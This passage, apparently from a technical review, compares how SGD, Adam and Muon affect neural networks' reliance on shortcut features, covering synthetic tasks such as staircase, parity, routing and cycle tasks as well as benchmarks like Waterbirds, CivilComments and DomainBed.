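| 90% | 36% | 60% | 100% |
| 95% | 19% | 44% | 100% |
| 99% | 4% | 20% | 100% |

The percentages give how fast the core feature grows once the network has learned the shortcut, relative to training without a shortcut. The calculation assumes that separate weights handle the two features, that $\epsilon$ is negligible and that the learning rate stays the same, which are only roughly true of real networks. Still, the calculation suggests why Adam's networks might learn more about the vehicles in MNIST-CIFAR, and why a more reliable digit worsens results with both optimisers when batches are small.

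A shortcut can slow the learning of the core feature without preventing it. When Qiu and colleagues trained networks with SGD on an unlimited supply of new artificial examples, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the shortcut was 99% reliable. With a fixed training set, a stronger or simpler shortcut made the final network less accurate. A likely reason is that the network can memorise the limited number of exceptions to the shortcut, after which little loss remains to drive learning of the core feature.

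Qiu and colleagues found that, on stacked images like those in MNIST-CIFAR, networks pretrained on other photographs relied much less on the shortcut than networks trained from random weights, even when the shortcut was very reliable. Vasudeva and colleagues used random weights for MNIST-CIFAR, so the gaps they found between SGD and Adam may be larger than those for pretrained networks.

### A Boolean task in which Adam drops the shortcut

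The artificial data of Qiu and colleagues make it possible to set the complexity of both features exactly. Each input is a list of entries that are +1 or −1. Some entries determine the core feature, others determine the shortcut, and the rest are irrelevant. Vasudeva and colleagues used a version in which both features are staircase functions. A staircase function of degree $d$ is +1 if

$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\dots+x_1x_2\cdots x_d\ge0$$

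and −1 otherwise. For the entries (1, −1, −1), the terms are 1, −1 and 1, so the sum is 1 and the function is +1. The name comes from the training curves, which fall in steps as a network learns the terms from shortest to longest. Each term makes the next one easier to learn. This makes staircase functions much easier than parity functions, which consist of the longest product alone.

In their main experiment, Vasudeva and colleagues trained a three-layer network with 20 neurons per hidden layer on 10,000 examples, using the best of several learning rates for each optimiser. Each input had 50 entries. Eight determined the label through a staircase function, one was a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time, and 41 were irrelevant.

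To measure what the network had learned, they retrained its last layer to predict either the core feature or the shortcut. They report the correlation between the new predictions and the feature being predicted, on data in which the core feature and the shortcut are independent. A correlation of 1 means every prediction is right, and 0.5 corresponds to 75% accuracy.

The table compares the optimisers at the lowest training loss that both reached. Each cell gives SGD's result first and Adam's second, averaged over five runs.

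| Initial weights | Test accuracy | Decoded core correlation | Decoded shortcut correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard scale | 89.6% / 97.9% | 0.51 / 0.87 | 0.78 / 0.36 |
| Normal, 0.1 of that scale | 96.1% / 97.8% | 0.79 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Normal, 0.01 of that scale | 95.0% / 98.1% | 0.75 / 0.89 | 0.95 / 0.40 |
| Uniform (software default) | 95.6% / 97.3% | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.54 / 0.42 |

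In every row, networks trained with Adam learn more of the core feature and retain less of the shortcut than those trained with SGD. The size of the difference depends on the initial weights, mainly because SGD's results vary with them. The paper's main text reports the first row, where test accuracy is 8.3 percentage points higher with Adam. In the other rows it is 1.7 to 3.1 points higher.

The test accuracies do not measure robustness to a shift, because the shortcut seems to be 90% reliable in the test examples, as it is in the training examples. A network that used only the shortcut would therefore score 90%. SGD's 89.6% in the first row would otherwise be hard to explain, since its decoded core correlation of 0.51 corresponds to about 75% accuracy. The decoded correlations are better evidence that SGD and Adam learned different features, though not of which features the original last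 layer used.

With nine core entries instead of eight, and uniform initial weights, SGD's test accuracy fell to 83.5% and Adam's to 94.2%. SGD's accuracy is now lower than the shortcut alone would give, so its network must sometimes be wrong where the shortcut is right. This is probably because it fitted exceptions in the training data using irrelevant entries. Some of SGD's disadvantage on this task is therefore ordinary overfitting.

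SGD's decoded core correlation also fell, from 0.75 to 0.23, while Adam's fell from 0.84 to 0.70. A small part of both falls may come from how the function treats ties. With eight entries the sum can be zero, which counts as +1, so a classifier that always answers +1 has a correlation of 0.27. With nine entries there are no ties, and the same classifier has a correlation of zero.

The training curves show that both optimisers learn the shortcut early. SGD's networks then slowly learn part of the core feature while keeping the shortcut. Adam's networks learn the core feature faster, and their decoded shortcut correlation soon drops. By the end of training, Adam's decoded core correlation is between 0.94 and 0.96 and its decoded shortcut correlation is between 0.20 and 0.36, depending on the initial weights, while SGD's results have hardly changed. Like SGD, Adam therefore shows a simplicity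 bias here in the order in which it learns the features, but it shows much less of one in the finished network.

It is less clear why Adam's networks drop the shortcut. One possible reason is that the shortcut hardly reduces the loss once a network predicts the label from the core feature with near certainty. But wider networks that Qiu and colleagues trained with SGD on similar data kept a reliable shortcut even after learning the core feature. Separate groups of neurons handled the two features, and most of the shortcut's neurons stayed as they were. Adam's networks had only 20 neurons per layer and so less room for separate groups, which may be partly why they dropped the shortcut.

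A network trained with Adam can still learn a shortcut. Qiu and colleagues used Adam as their default optimiser to train networks on stacked images of digits and vehicles, in which the digit was the shortcut. After they retrained the last layer to predict the digit, the network did so perfectly.

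## Experiments in which the ranking reverses or disappears

Adam resisted coloured patches and stacked digits better than SGD did, but those shortcuts were conspicuous as well as simple. When Dragutinović and colleagues planted a simple but faint shortcut, SGD did better than Adam and Muon. In other tasks, SGD does better without any shortcut, or all optimisers fail alike. Adam and Muon also often differ from each other, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other. SGD runs with momentum in all the network experiments below except the routing task.

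### A pixel that gives away the digit

Dragutinović and colleagues added one pixel to every MNIST training image, at a position determined by the digit, so the digit's shape and the pixel's position each predict the label perfectly. They trained a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, with SGD, Adam and Muon, using the best learning rate for each. Training ran for ten epochs with a batch size of 64.

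Three kinds of test image show what a network relies on:

- ordinary images, with the pixel in the right place;
- images without the pixel;
- images with a misplaced pixel, where a four carries the pixel that belongs to the threes.

For the last kind, the researchers counted how often the network answered with the digit and how often with the pixel.

With the pixel at its default intensity of 1, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy on images without the pixel than Adam or Muon. Until that peak, SGD's accuracy on these images stayed close to its accuracy on ordinary images, so its network had relied almost entirely on the digit. Muon's accuracies on the two kinds of image diverged earlier. By the end of training, when the digit and the pixel conflicted, SGD's network followed the digit more often and Muon's followed the pixel more often. The SGD network's tendency to follow the digit remained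 stable in a run ten times as long.

With both SGD and Muon, a linear classifier fitted to the network's last hidden layer could recover either feature perfectly, so the network trained with Muon still encoded the digit. The networks differed in how strongly their final answers depended on each feature.

As Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter, SGD's lead over Muon shrank until Muon performed better. The pixel stayed just as simple and reliable, so neither property can explain the reversal.

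### Why brightness changes the ranking

GD learns the strongest component first, while simplified Muon learns all components together. In a linear model, doubling the pixel's intensity doubles the strength of its component without changing the strength of the digit's component. GD therefore learns the digit before a dim pixel but after a bright enough one.

The earlier diagonal network with features $2y$ and $y$ shows the effect on predictions. GD relied almost entirely on the stronger feature, while signGD, which matches simplified Muon on this network, got two thirds of its output from that feature. Suppose one feature is a shortcut that reverses at test time, and the other is a core feature whose strength varies from image to image. The table shows how strong the core feature must be, relative to its strength in training, for the network to answer correctly.

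| Shortcut | GD | SignGD |
|---|---|---|
| The weaker feature | More than 0.07% | More than 50% |
| The stronger feature | More than about 1,400 times | More than twice |

GD gets almost everything right when the shortcut is weak and almost everything wrong when it is strong. SignGD's accuracy falls between these extremes in both cases, so it does worse than GD with the weak shortcut and better with the strong one.

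This account explains the order of learning better than the final preferences. Dragutinović and colleagues assumed a strength for each feature, and their modelled accuracy curves matched the observed shapes well. But in the linear theory a component's final strength depends only on the data, yet the digit ended up as the stronger feature with SGD and the pixel with Muon. Something else, perhaps the nonlinear network or the cross-entropy loss, must contribute to the difference.

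The use of peak accuracy also matters. This is the highest accuracy at any point in training, and finding that point requires test images without the shortcut, so someone with only ordinary images would not know when to stop. SGD's advantage at intensity 1 does not depend entirely on using the peak, because its network still relied more on the digit at the end of training. For other intensities, the comparison uses only peaks. Vasudeva and colleagues compared optimisers at a fixed, low training loss in the coloured-patch experiment, so the two results also refer to different stages of training.

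In two variants, the pixel appeared in only 95% or 90% of the training images. When present, it always indicated the correct digit, unlike the unreliable digits in MNIST-CIFAR. The images without it force a network to learn the digit, and all three optimisers reached almost perfect peak accuracy on test images without the pixel. The researchers therefore compared peak accuracy on images with a misplaced pixel. SGD was again best when the pixel was dim, but a brighter pixel hurt SGD more than Adam or Muon.

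### Shortcuts that are nearly always right

A shortcut can also be strong in that it reliably predicts the label. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves how this affects SGD. Each input is a list of $d$ entries that are +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule known as XOR. The third entry is a shortcut that matches the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. SGD trains both layers of a two-layer ReLU network on fresh batches with the logistic loss.

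The theorem assumes that $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as the inputs get longer. After about as many steps as SGD would need to learn XOR without the shortcut, the network is right on nearly all examples where the shortcut holds and wrong on nearly all the others. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that SGD eventually learns XOR when $\lambda$ is fixed. The network then keeps the shortcut in a separate group of neurons, as Qiu and colleagues also observed.

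The pixel in the main digit experiment also always predicted the label correctly, yet SGD learned the digit first. One difference is that neither XOR entry predicts the label on its own, so the core feature contributes almost nothing to the first gradients. The individual pixels of a handwritten digit carry some information about the label, so the digit can compete with the shortcut from the first step.

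*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) compared all three optimisers on a task where the core feature has this kind of head start. The label is the majority of 17 random signs, each of which matches it about 60% of the time. A stronger signal, the shortcut, matches the label in 90% of training examples and 50% of test examples. The network sees every sign through eight noisy inputs, among thousands of irrelevant ones. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

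| Optimiser | All examples | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong | All examples, trained without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 67.19 | 98.16 | 35.68 | 80.41 |
| Adam | 67.47 | 96.21 | 38.25 | 79.80 |
| Muon | 62.19 | 99.03 | 24.72 | 79.92 |

Muon relied on the shortcut most, and Adam's overall lead over SGD was too small to be consistent across runs. All three optimisers could learn the majority rule when the shortcut was absent, so the differences in the middle columns come from competition between the shortcut and the majority rule.

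The near-tie between Adam and SGD is surprising, because equal steps should help when many weak signals compete with one strong one. In a linear model after one step of GD, the shortcut in a typical example where it is wrong contributes about 2.6 units towards the wrong class, and the 17 signs together contribute only 0.9 towards the right one, so the prediction is wrong. After one step of signGD, the contributions are about 1.8 and 3.8, so the prediction is right. The trained networks did not show this advantage. Two possible reasons are that small batches make Adam less like signGD, and that signGD also takes large steps on the thousands of irrelevant inputs. The experiment does not show which of these matters.

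### Combinations that never appeared in training

Learning strong components first can help even without a shortcut, when many parts of a task share the same structure. Dragutinović and colleagues showed this with a routing task. A linear network receives one of the numbers 1 to 4 from one of seven sources and must send the vector for that number to one of seven outputs. Each source represents the numbers with its own set of vectors. Each source also has its own encoder and each output its own decoder, but all share one hidden layer.

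The training data covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and output. Networks trained with SGD and with spectral gradient descent, a simplified form of Muon, both fitted these perfectly. The SGD network also gave correct answers for the other 35, while the spectral network mostly failed on them. The SGD network's hidden layer used about four directions, which is all the task needs, and the spectral network's used many more. Dragutinović and colleagues did not include Adam in this comparison.

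The explanation is similar to that for the pixel. Under GD, a component of the hidden layer that is used for many combinations grows faster than one used for a single combination, because all of those combinations contribute to its gradient. Once the shared components have fitted the data, the remaining loss is too small for the others to grow much. Spectral gradient descent removes the shared components' faster growth, so the network can memorise each combination separately.

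Each training batch in this task contained only 14 examples. Jacobs and Burkholz found that noise from small batches can make Muon learn components in sequence again, but that did not help here. One possible reason is that noise restores the order of learning without fully restoring GD's preference in the final solution. For diagonal networks with $L$ layers and very small initial weights, Jacobs and Burkholz show that noisy signGD settles on the fit with the smallest value of

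$$\sum_i |\theta_i|^{\,1+1/L},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the product of the weights for feature $i$. GD minimises the sum of the absolute values instead, which favours solutions with few features more strongly. In the example with features $2y$ and $y$ and two layers, noisy signGD takes 89% of its output from the stronger feature, which is still less than GD does. Three layers raise it to 94%. We can't say how far this result carries over to the routing network, whose weight matrices are not diagonal.

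### Counting around a circle

The cycle task tests for shared structure in a transformer. Each sequence moves around a circle of eight numbers in fixed steps. A step of 2 gives 1, 3, 5, 7, 1 and so on, and a step of −2 gives 1, 7, 5, 3, 1. The transformer has two attention layers with two heads each and learns to predict the next number. Dragutinović and colleagues trained it on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and tested it on −2.

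With SGD, the transformer learned to predict the unseen step of −2 almost as well as the step of 2. With Muon, it did well on the steps it had seen in training but badly on the unseen one. Adam and AdamW also failed on the unseen step, although their loss curves looked different from Muon's. SGD and Muon differed in the same way when the researchers withheld −1 instead, and when each layer had three or four heads.

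Dragutinović and colleagues take SGD's success to mean that its network has learned the common structure of forward and backward steps. But the network could also succeed with a simpler rule, copying the number from eight places earlier, because eight equal steps around a circle of eight numbers always lead back to the starting number. The sequences contain 80 numbers, so copying would work for all but the first eight. SGD found a rule that applies to every step size and the other optimisers did not, but the test does not show which rule SGD found.

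The researchers suggest that Muon spreads related step sizes over separate heads because it trains all heads at once. SGD's network did rely mainly on one head per layer, while Muon's used both about equally. But Muon also failed when each layer had only one head, so the division between heads cannot be the whole explanation. Neither stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, nor introducing the step sizes gradually helped Muon. With AdamW, activating the weights gradually, one head after another, helped the transformer learn the unseen step, though success depended heavily on the learning rate.

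SGD's success is fragile as well. The main experiment used squared error and a transformer made only of attention layers. SGD failed on the unseen step after any one of these changes:

- With cross-entropy loss, neither SGD nor Muon generalised, and SGD's loss eventually exploded.
- With layer normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard size, both failed.
- With MLP layers (ordinary fully connected layers) after the attention layers, both failed.

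SGD also struggled when the heads had a lower rank. Language models normally combine cross-entropy loss, normalisation and MLP layers, so the cycle task is only weak evidence that SGD would generalise better than Muon in a language model. The task does show that Muon and Adam can miss a common rule that SGD finds in the same network.

### Shared structure that Muon does learn

Muon generalises faster than AdamW on at least one rule of this kind. *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (2026) trained networks on modular addition, which is addition around a circle. Networks often fit their training examples on this task long before they generalise, which is called grokking. At a learning rate of 0.001, Muon generalised after 1,856 steps on average. AdamW first reached the same threshold after 2,372 steps, but needed 4,488 to stay there. A version of Muon that only equalises the components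 was about as fast as the full version. So equalising the components, which seems to prevent generalisation in the cycle task, speeds it up here compared with AdamW. These results don't show how SGD would rank.

Whether equal learning helps may depend on whether the task needs the more specific components. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, analyse a linear classifier whose classes fall into groups, such as breeds of dog. Each class shares one feature with the rest of its group and has another of its own that is at least as strong. They prove that, with many classes, simplified Muon separates the correct class from its closest competitor by a wider average gap than signGD does at the same training loss. The gap is also wider than GD's until the loss becomes extremely small.

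In that model, the shared feature alone is not enough to distinguish a beagle from a golden retriever, so learning the specific features well is an advantage. In the routing task, the specific components only duplicate what the shared ones could do. The theorem also shows that Adam's rescaling of individual weights leaves the shared and specific components less balanced than Muon does.

### Irrelevant inputs

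A network can also fit its training data using inputs that are unrelated to the label. Zhang and Liu studied this in networks with 3,124 inputs and one hidden layer of 256 neurons, trained on 8,192 examples. In one of their tasks, only 80 of the inputs matter. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of ten terms, each a product of one to four random signs. In the hardest examples, which make up half of the data, the nine easier terms nearly cancel and the product of four signs decides the label.

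The table shows test accuracy on the hardest examples, in per cent. Guessing would give 50%.

| Treatment of the irrelevant inputs | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.24 | 50.40 | 49.86 |
| Set to zero after training | 50.11 | 50.20 | 50.48 |
| Kept, but with their weights frozen during training | 70.56 | 68.47 | 69.00 |
| Set to zero during training and testing | 83.05 | 79.71 | 72.76 |

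With ordinary training, all three optimisers fail on these examples. Freezing the first-layer weights attached to irrelevant inputs at their random initial values is alone enough to raise accuracy to between 68% and 71%. Those inputs still affect the network, but training cannot adapt to them. Removing the inputs after training does not help, so the harm comes from what the network learns while it can adapt to them.

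Chance correlations offer one reason for the harm. Most of the irrelevant inputs, 2,724 of them, are pure noise. In a sample of this size, each has a covariance with the label of about 0.006, and the square root of the sum of their squared covariances is about 0.32. A network can use these accidental patterns to reduce its training loss, which leaves less loss to drive learning of the four-way product. But this can't be the full explanation, because freezing the noise inputs alone left accuracy at about 50%. So did freezing only the other 320 irrelevant inputs, which encode products of signs unrelated to the label.

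Changing the optimiser made almost no difference in Zhang and Liu's experiments, where all 20 optimiser configurations scored between 49.86% and 50.53% on the hardest examples. SGD had no advantage over the adaptive optimisers in these experiments, although in Wilson and colleagues' linear example it avoided the useless features that misled the adaptive optimisers.

The freezing experiment reduces the number of trainable weights from 800,514 to 21,250, so part of the improvement could come from having fewer trainable weights, regardless of which ones are frozen. Removing misleading inputs does not always work. In another task with a weaker signal and fewer hard examples, accuracy on the hardest group stayed between 50% and 53% even after Zhang and Liu removed every irrelevant input and every shortcut.

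In an earlier experiment with eight classes, irrelevant inputs lowered AdamW's accuracy much more than SGD's. Freezing the weights on those inputs raised AdamW's accuracy from 44.73% to 95.07%, and SGD's only from 96.86% to 98.22%. But this was a single run with a learning rate of 0.05 for both optimisers, 50 times Adam's default. AdamW's low score may therefore be due as much to a poor learning rate as to how it handles irrelevant inputs.

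### A lead on rare cases that disappears

Irrelevant inputs can also create a difference between optimisers. Another of Zhang and Liu's tasks has three kinds of example, which make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the data. In each kind, the product of a different pair of signs determines the label. The table shows percentage accuracy on the rarest kind.

| Training | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.58 | 55.96 | 67.56 |
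| Weights on the background noise frozen | 84.87 | 88.59 | 84.37 |

Muon leads SGD by 12 percentage points, which is consistent with the advantage that theory predicts for it on imbalanced data. Freezing the weights on the background noise removes this lead, even though the rare examples remain just as rare. The gap shrank by 12 to 13 points in each of the three runs, so Muon's lead depends on the background noise as well as the imbalance. Equal learning of components could still explain the lead, if it helps the network learn a rare pattern before fitting the noise.

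With ordinary training, Adam's accuracy over all three kinds of example was about 72%, compared with 86% for SGD and 87% for Muon. This task also contains a shortcut, which matches the label in 65% of training examples. Where the shortcut was wrong, Muon scored 83.44%, SGD 81.69% and Adam 72.26%. Muon was the least misled by the shortcut here but the most misled in the majority task, so we can't treat its reliance on shortcuts as fixed. The two tasks' shortcuts also differed in reliability, which may explain part of the change.

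Muon was more accurate, but its predicted probabilities were worse. Its average cross-entropy loss on the test data was 47.97, compared with 0.63 for SGD and 1.64 for Adam. A loss this high means that the network assigned extremely high probabilities to many of its wrong answers.

### Parity, where no simple feature exists

Zhang and Liu also compared the optimisers on parity functions that had no shortcut and no irrelevant inputs. The label is the product of $k$ random signs, where $k$ is the order of the parity. Knowing all but one of the signs gives no information about the label, so a network cannot make progress by learning a simpler part first. The network has 64 hidden neurons and receives the signs through 32 noisy inputs. The table compares test accuracy (%) with the best that any predictor could achieve.

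| Order | SGD | Adam | Muon | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.16 | 98.60 | 97.55 | 99.98 |
| 9 | 91.95 | 89.47 | 84.60 | 99.93 |
| 10 | 84.78 | 78.14 | 74.96 | 99.84 |
| 11 | 63.44 | 55.84 | 52.25 | 99.71 |

Up to order eight the optimisers are almost equal, and Adam is slightly ahead of SGD at orders seven and eight. SGD leads at orders nine to eleven, and from order thirteen all three are at chance. At order eleven their training accuracies are within about a point of each other, so SGD leads there because it generalises better, not because it fits the training data better.

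Vasudeva and colleagues found the opposite ranking of SGD and Adam on staircase functions. Unlike parity, these functions have shorter terms that provide simpler steps. This difference may explain why the ranking changes, but the two experiments also used different networks and noise levels, and only the staircase task had a shortcut. Even so, the parity result is evidence against the idea that Adam is generally better at learning complex functions.

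The comparison between SGD and Adam is more reliable than the comparison with Muon. At orders nine to eleven, the best learning rates for SGD and Adam lay inside the range that Zhang and Liu searched. Muon did best at the lowest rate they tried, so a lower one might have improved its results. For SGD at order ten, extending the search to lower rates raised validation accuracy from 81.45% to 85.36%, a gain more than half the size of SGD's lead over Adam on the test data.

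## Benchmark comparisons on natural images and text

Researchers have less control over the shortcut in real photographs and text than in data where they plant it themselves. Two large comparisons on real data reach opposite conclusions. Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam outperformed SGD on all four of their datasets. Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained more than 20,000 models and found that non-adaptive optimisers did better on most tasks. But many of the differences are small, and the two studies mostly test different kinds of shift. Their results do conflict on CivilComments, the only dataset they share.

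### Four datasets with subgroups

Vasudeva and colleagues used four standard benchmarks. In each one, a simple spurious feature usually predicts the label.

- In Waterbirds, the shortcut is the background behind the bird.
- In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the network has to say whether a person is blond. The shortcut is gender, because very few of the men are.
- In MultiNLI, the network reads two sentences and has to say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is negation words, which often appear in contradictions.
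- In CivilComments, the network has to say whether an online comment is toxic. The shortcut is any mention of a demographic attribute such as religion, because these mentions are correlated with toxicity.

The groups that break the pattern can be tiny. According to *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), blond men make up about 1% of CelebA's training data, about the same share as waterbirds on land in Waterbirds. Researchers still use these benchmarks. For example, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses three of the four.

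Vasudeva and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks, meaning they continued training them on the new task. They used ResNet-50, a standard image network, for the photographs and BERT, a transformer, for the text. They kept the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data and averaged the results over four runs. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | SGD, worst group | Adam, worst group | SGD, average | Adam, average |
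|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 71.95 ± 0.94 | 73.44 ± 2.57 | 85.74 ± 0.34 | 86.33 ± 1.09 |
| CelebA | 67.64 ± 3.09 | 68.19 ± 2.66 | 93.73 ± 0.32 | 94.10 ± 1.11 |
| MultiNLI | 54.38 ± 1.59 | 67.21 ± 1.93 | 80.17 ± 0.78 | 81.78 ± 0.16 |
| CivilComments | 43.72 ± 4.22 | 69.64 ± 2.18 | 72.99 ± 1.68 | 83.71 ± 0.98 |

Adam has the higher mean in every comparison, but on the two image datasets the gaps in worst-group accuracy are within the error ranges. The gap on Waterbirds is 1.49 points, while Adam's error range is ±2.57. The gap on CelebA is 0.55 points, and both error ranges are several times larger. Vasudeva and colleagues say their image results challenge the common view that SGD generalises better than Adam on images. The results on MNIST-CIFAR, which stacks images of digits and vehicles, support that challenge, but those on Waterbirds and CelebA show no clear difference. Vasudeva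 and colleagues also tried two learning rates and two strengths of weight decay for Adam on these datasets, but only one setting for SGD.

The gaps on the text datasets are far too large to be noise. MultiNLI is the more convincing case because Adam leads by 12.8 points in the worst group but by only 1.6 points on average. We would expect this difference if BERT relied less on negation words when trained with Adam.

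On CivilComments, SGD's average accuracy is also 10.7 points lower than Adam's. SGD may therefore have trained BERT badly in general, and if so, the low worst-group accuracy would be weak evidence about shortcuts. Practitioners normally use Adam or AdamW for language because SGD often trains transformers poorly.

The average for CelebA cannot weight each group equally, although Vasudeva and colleagues describe their averages as group-balanced. If one of the four groups has an accuracy of 67.64%, the mean of the four is at most 91.91%, but the reported average is 93.73%. It must therefore give more weight to the larger groups. Vasudeva and colleagues do not say how the other averages were weighted in practice.

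### A sweep of over 20,000 models

Naganuma and colleagues compared three non-adaptive optimisers (plain SGD, SGD with momentum, and Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights) with two adaptive ones, RMSProp and Adam. They kept $\epsilon$ small enough for RMSProp and Adam to remain adaptive. They tuned the learning rate and other settings by automated search, usually with at least 200 runs for each optimiser on each dataset.

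Seven of the ten datasets come from DomainBed, a collection of image benchmarks in which the test images come from a domain that was absent from training:

- PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet change the style of the images, for example from photographs to paintings or clip art.
- VLCS combines photographs from four existing collections.
- Terra Incognita contains images from cameras at different locations.
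- Rotated MNIST turns handwritten digits by different angles.
- Coloured MNIST changes the link between a digit's colour and its label.

The other three datasets are the Backgrounds Challenge, which replaces the background of each photograph with one from another photograph, and two text datasets from WILDS, CivilComments and Amazon-WILDS. In Amazon-WILDS, a network predicts star ratings from the text of reviews and is scored by its accuracy for the user at the tenth percentile. Naganuma and colleagues also ran PACS and Coloured MNIST with a second type of network, which brings the total to twelve tasks.

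The table compares out-of-distribution accuracy in three ways. The first column shows the best single model, selected using the test data. The second averages the ten models with the highest accuracy on validation data from the training domains. The third averages all models in the highest band of in-distribution accuracy. Each cell gives the percentage for the better non-adaptive optimiser, then for the better adaptive one.

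| Task | Best model | Top ten on validation data | Highest in-distribution band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 95.4 / 96.4 | 93.1 / 95.8 | 87.8 / 94.4 |
| Coloured MNIST, small network | 40.6 / 89.3 | 10.4 / 10.1 | 12.9 / 22.8 |
| Coloured MNIST, ResNet-20 | 33.5 / 31.5 | 11.0 / 10.1 | 19.6 / 21.7 |
| VLCS | 99.4 / 99.3 | 98.3 / 96.8 | 98.0 / 94.5 |
| PACS, ResNet-50 | 89.6 / 89.3 | 85.6 / 82.4 | 79.7 / 75.0 |
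| PACS, vision transformer | 91.8 / 91.3 | 90.3 / 90.1 | 87.1 / 85.2 |
| Office-Home | 65.0 / 63.8 | 62.7 / 60.1 | 61.1 / 57.7 |
| Terra Incognita | 63.2 / 62.3 | 46.8 / 44.5 | 42.6 / 42.0 |
| DomainNet | 62.2 / 58.5 | 58.2 / 55.7 | 57.5 / 56.1 |
| Backgrounds Challenge | 80.1 / 77.9 | 79.0 / 75.6 | 75.0 / 69.1 |
| Amazon-WILDS | 54.7 / 53.3 | 54.1 / 52.4 | 52.2 / 51.7 |
| CivilComments | 60.1 / 46.8 | 50.4 / 33.1 | 44.8 / 23.6 |

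Non-adaptive optimisers lead in 10 of the 12 tasks in the first column, 11 in the second and 9 in the third. Naganuma and colleagues report that these optimisers lead in 11 of 12 tasks at matched in-distribution accuracy, but that count comes from the second column, and the matched comparison is in the third. The matching there is also loose, because each accuracy band is ten percentage points wide.

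Several of the leads are very small. The gap between the best models is 0.14 points on VLCS and 0.25 points on PACS with ResNet-50. When only the random seed changed, Adam's accuracy on PACS ranged from 81.20% to 87.06%, so a 0.25-point lead is not evidence that one optimiser is better. SGD with momentum varied less, from 86.47% to 87.74%.

SGD's advantage on PACS is clearer when the test data play no part in choosing the model, with a gap of 3.2 points between the two optimisers' top ten models. In a separate comparison, SGD with momentum and Adam both had an in-distribution accuracy of 96.8%, but on the unseen style SGD scored 87.0% and Adam 83.9%. Adam can therefore produce a model about as robust as SGD's best, but a high validation score is a less reliable sign of robustness with Adam than with SGD. SGD's lead on PACS fell to between 0.01 and 0.85 points with three alternative training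 objectives designed to improve robustness, mostly because SGD did worse.

The lead on Amazon-WILDS is equally fragile. Scores move in steps of 1.33 points, presumably because each user in the test set wrote 75 reviews, which would make the gap between the best models a single review. Naganuma and colleagues also tried eight learning-rate schedules on this dataset. SGD with momentum did better than Adam with two of them, did worse with two, and tied with four.

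Naganuma and colleagues also tested each DomainBed dataset on only one unseen domain, for example art in PACS and clip art in DomainNet, so the results could differ if another domain were held out. Still, most of the differences favour the non-adaptive optimisers, and this is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

### What the sweep says about shortcuts

Most of these tasks do not test whether SGD relies on simple shortcuts. A network trained on photographs may fail to recognise paintings because the core feature itself looks different. It may also have used a shortcut, but the benchmark does not identify one. SGD's lead on PACS or Terra Incognita is therefore compatible with Vasudeva and colleagues' narrower claim about data where simplicity bias is harmful, but it does count against using Adam as a general remedy for distribution shift.

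Three of the datasets contain an identified shortcut: the Backgrounds Challenge, Coloured MNIST and CivilComments. The Backgrounds Challenge is the closest to Waterbirds. Naganuma and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from random weights on ImageNet and tested it on images with random backgrounds. Both optimisers had the same best in-distribution accuracy, but on the altered images SGD with momentum reached 80.09% and Adam 77.90%. Among the top ten models, the gap was 3.4 points, with error ranges of 0.5 for SGD and 1.5 for Adam.

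This is the best evidence in the sweep that Adam can rely more than SGD on a shortcut in natural images. It isn't conclusive, because pasting an object onto a new background also creates unnatural edges and lighting, and Adam's networks may have been more sensitive to those. The test also mixes backgrounds at random and does not single out the images whose background suggests another class. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that Adam's advantage on planted shortcuts carries over to ordinary photographs.

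### Why Adam can win on Coloured MNIST

In Coloured MNIST, the network must separate digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. Random flips make 15% of the labels wrong. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training domain and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. On the test, a network that uses only colour scores 10%, one that uses only the digit's shape scores 85%, and guessing scores 50%.

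When models were chosen on the test data, the best plain SGD model with a small convolutional network scored 34.01% and the best Adam model 73.92%. Vasudeva and colleagues also found that Adam relied less than SGD on a coloured patch. But Adam's advantage disappeared when models were chosen by validation accuracy. The top ten models for every optimiser then averaged about 10%, so they had learned the colour rule.

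Validation accuracy helps little here because the two rules are almost equally good on the training domains. The digit's shape predicts the label correctly in 85% of the images, and so does colour if the two domains are equally large. Networks trained with Adam could have reached the same validation score by learning the shape, but the top ten learned the colour. They prefer the simple feature just as networks trained with SGD do.

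Naganuma and colleagues attribute Adam's high scores to overfitting. Some of Adam's networks fitted 100% of the training labels, which is possible only by memorising the random flips. They argue that these networks failed to learn the colour rule, and that this happened to help because following the rule lowers test accuracy. Averaged over Adam's best runs, training and test accuracy rose together during training, while neither rose with SGD.

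Memorisation cannot be the full explanation. A network that has only memorised its training labels has no rule for classifying new images, so it will score about 50%. Overfitting could therefore raise test accuracy from 10% to 50%, but Adam's best model reached 73.92%. It must have used the digit's shape to some extent, or used colour in the reverse direction.

The best RMSProp score, 89.30%, must come from something like a reversed colour rule, which predicts the opposite of what the colour meant in training and would score 90%. A network that reads the digits cannot exceed 85%, apart from small chance variation, because 15% of the labels are wrong. A network with the reversed rule would do badly on the training domains, so it is probably a failed run from the search, which choosing models on the test data would select as the best.

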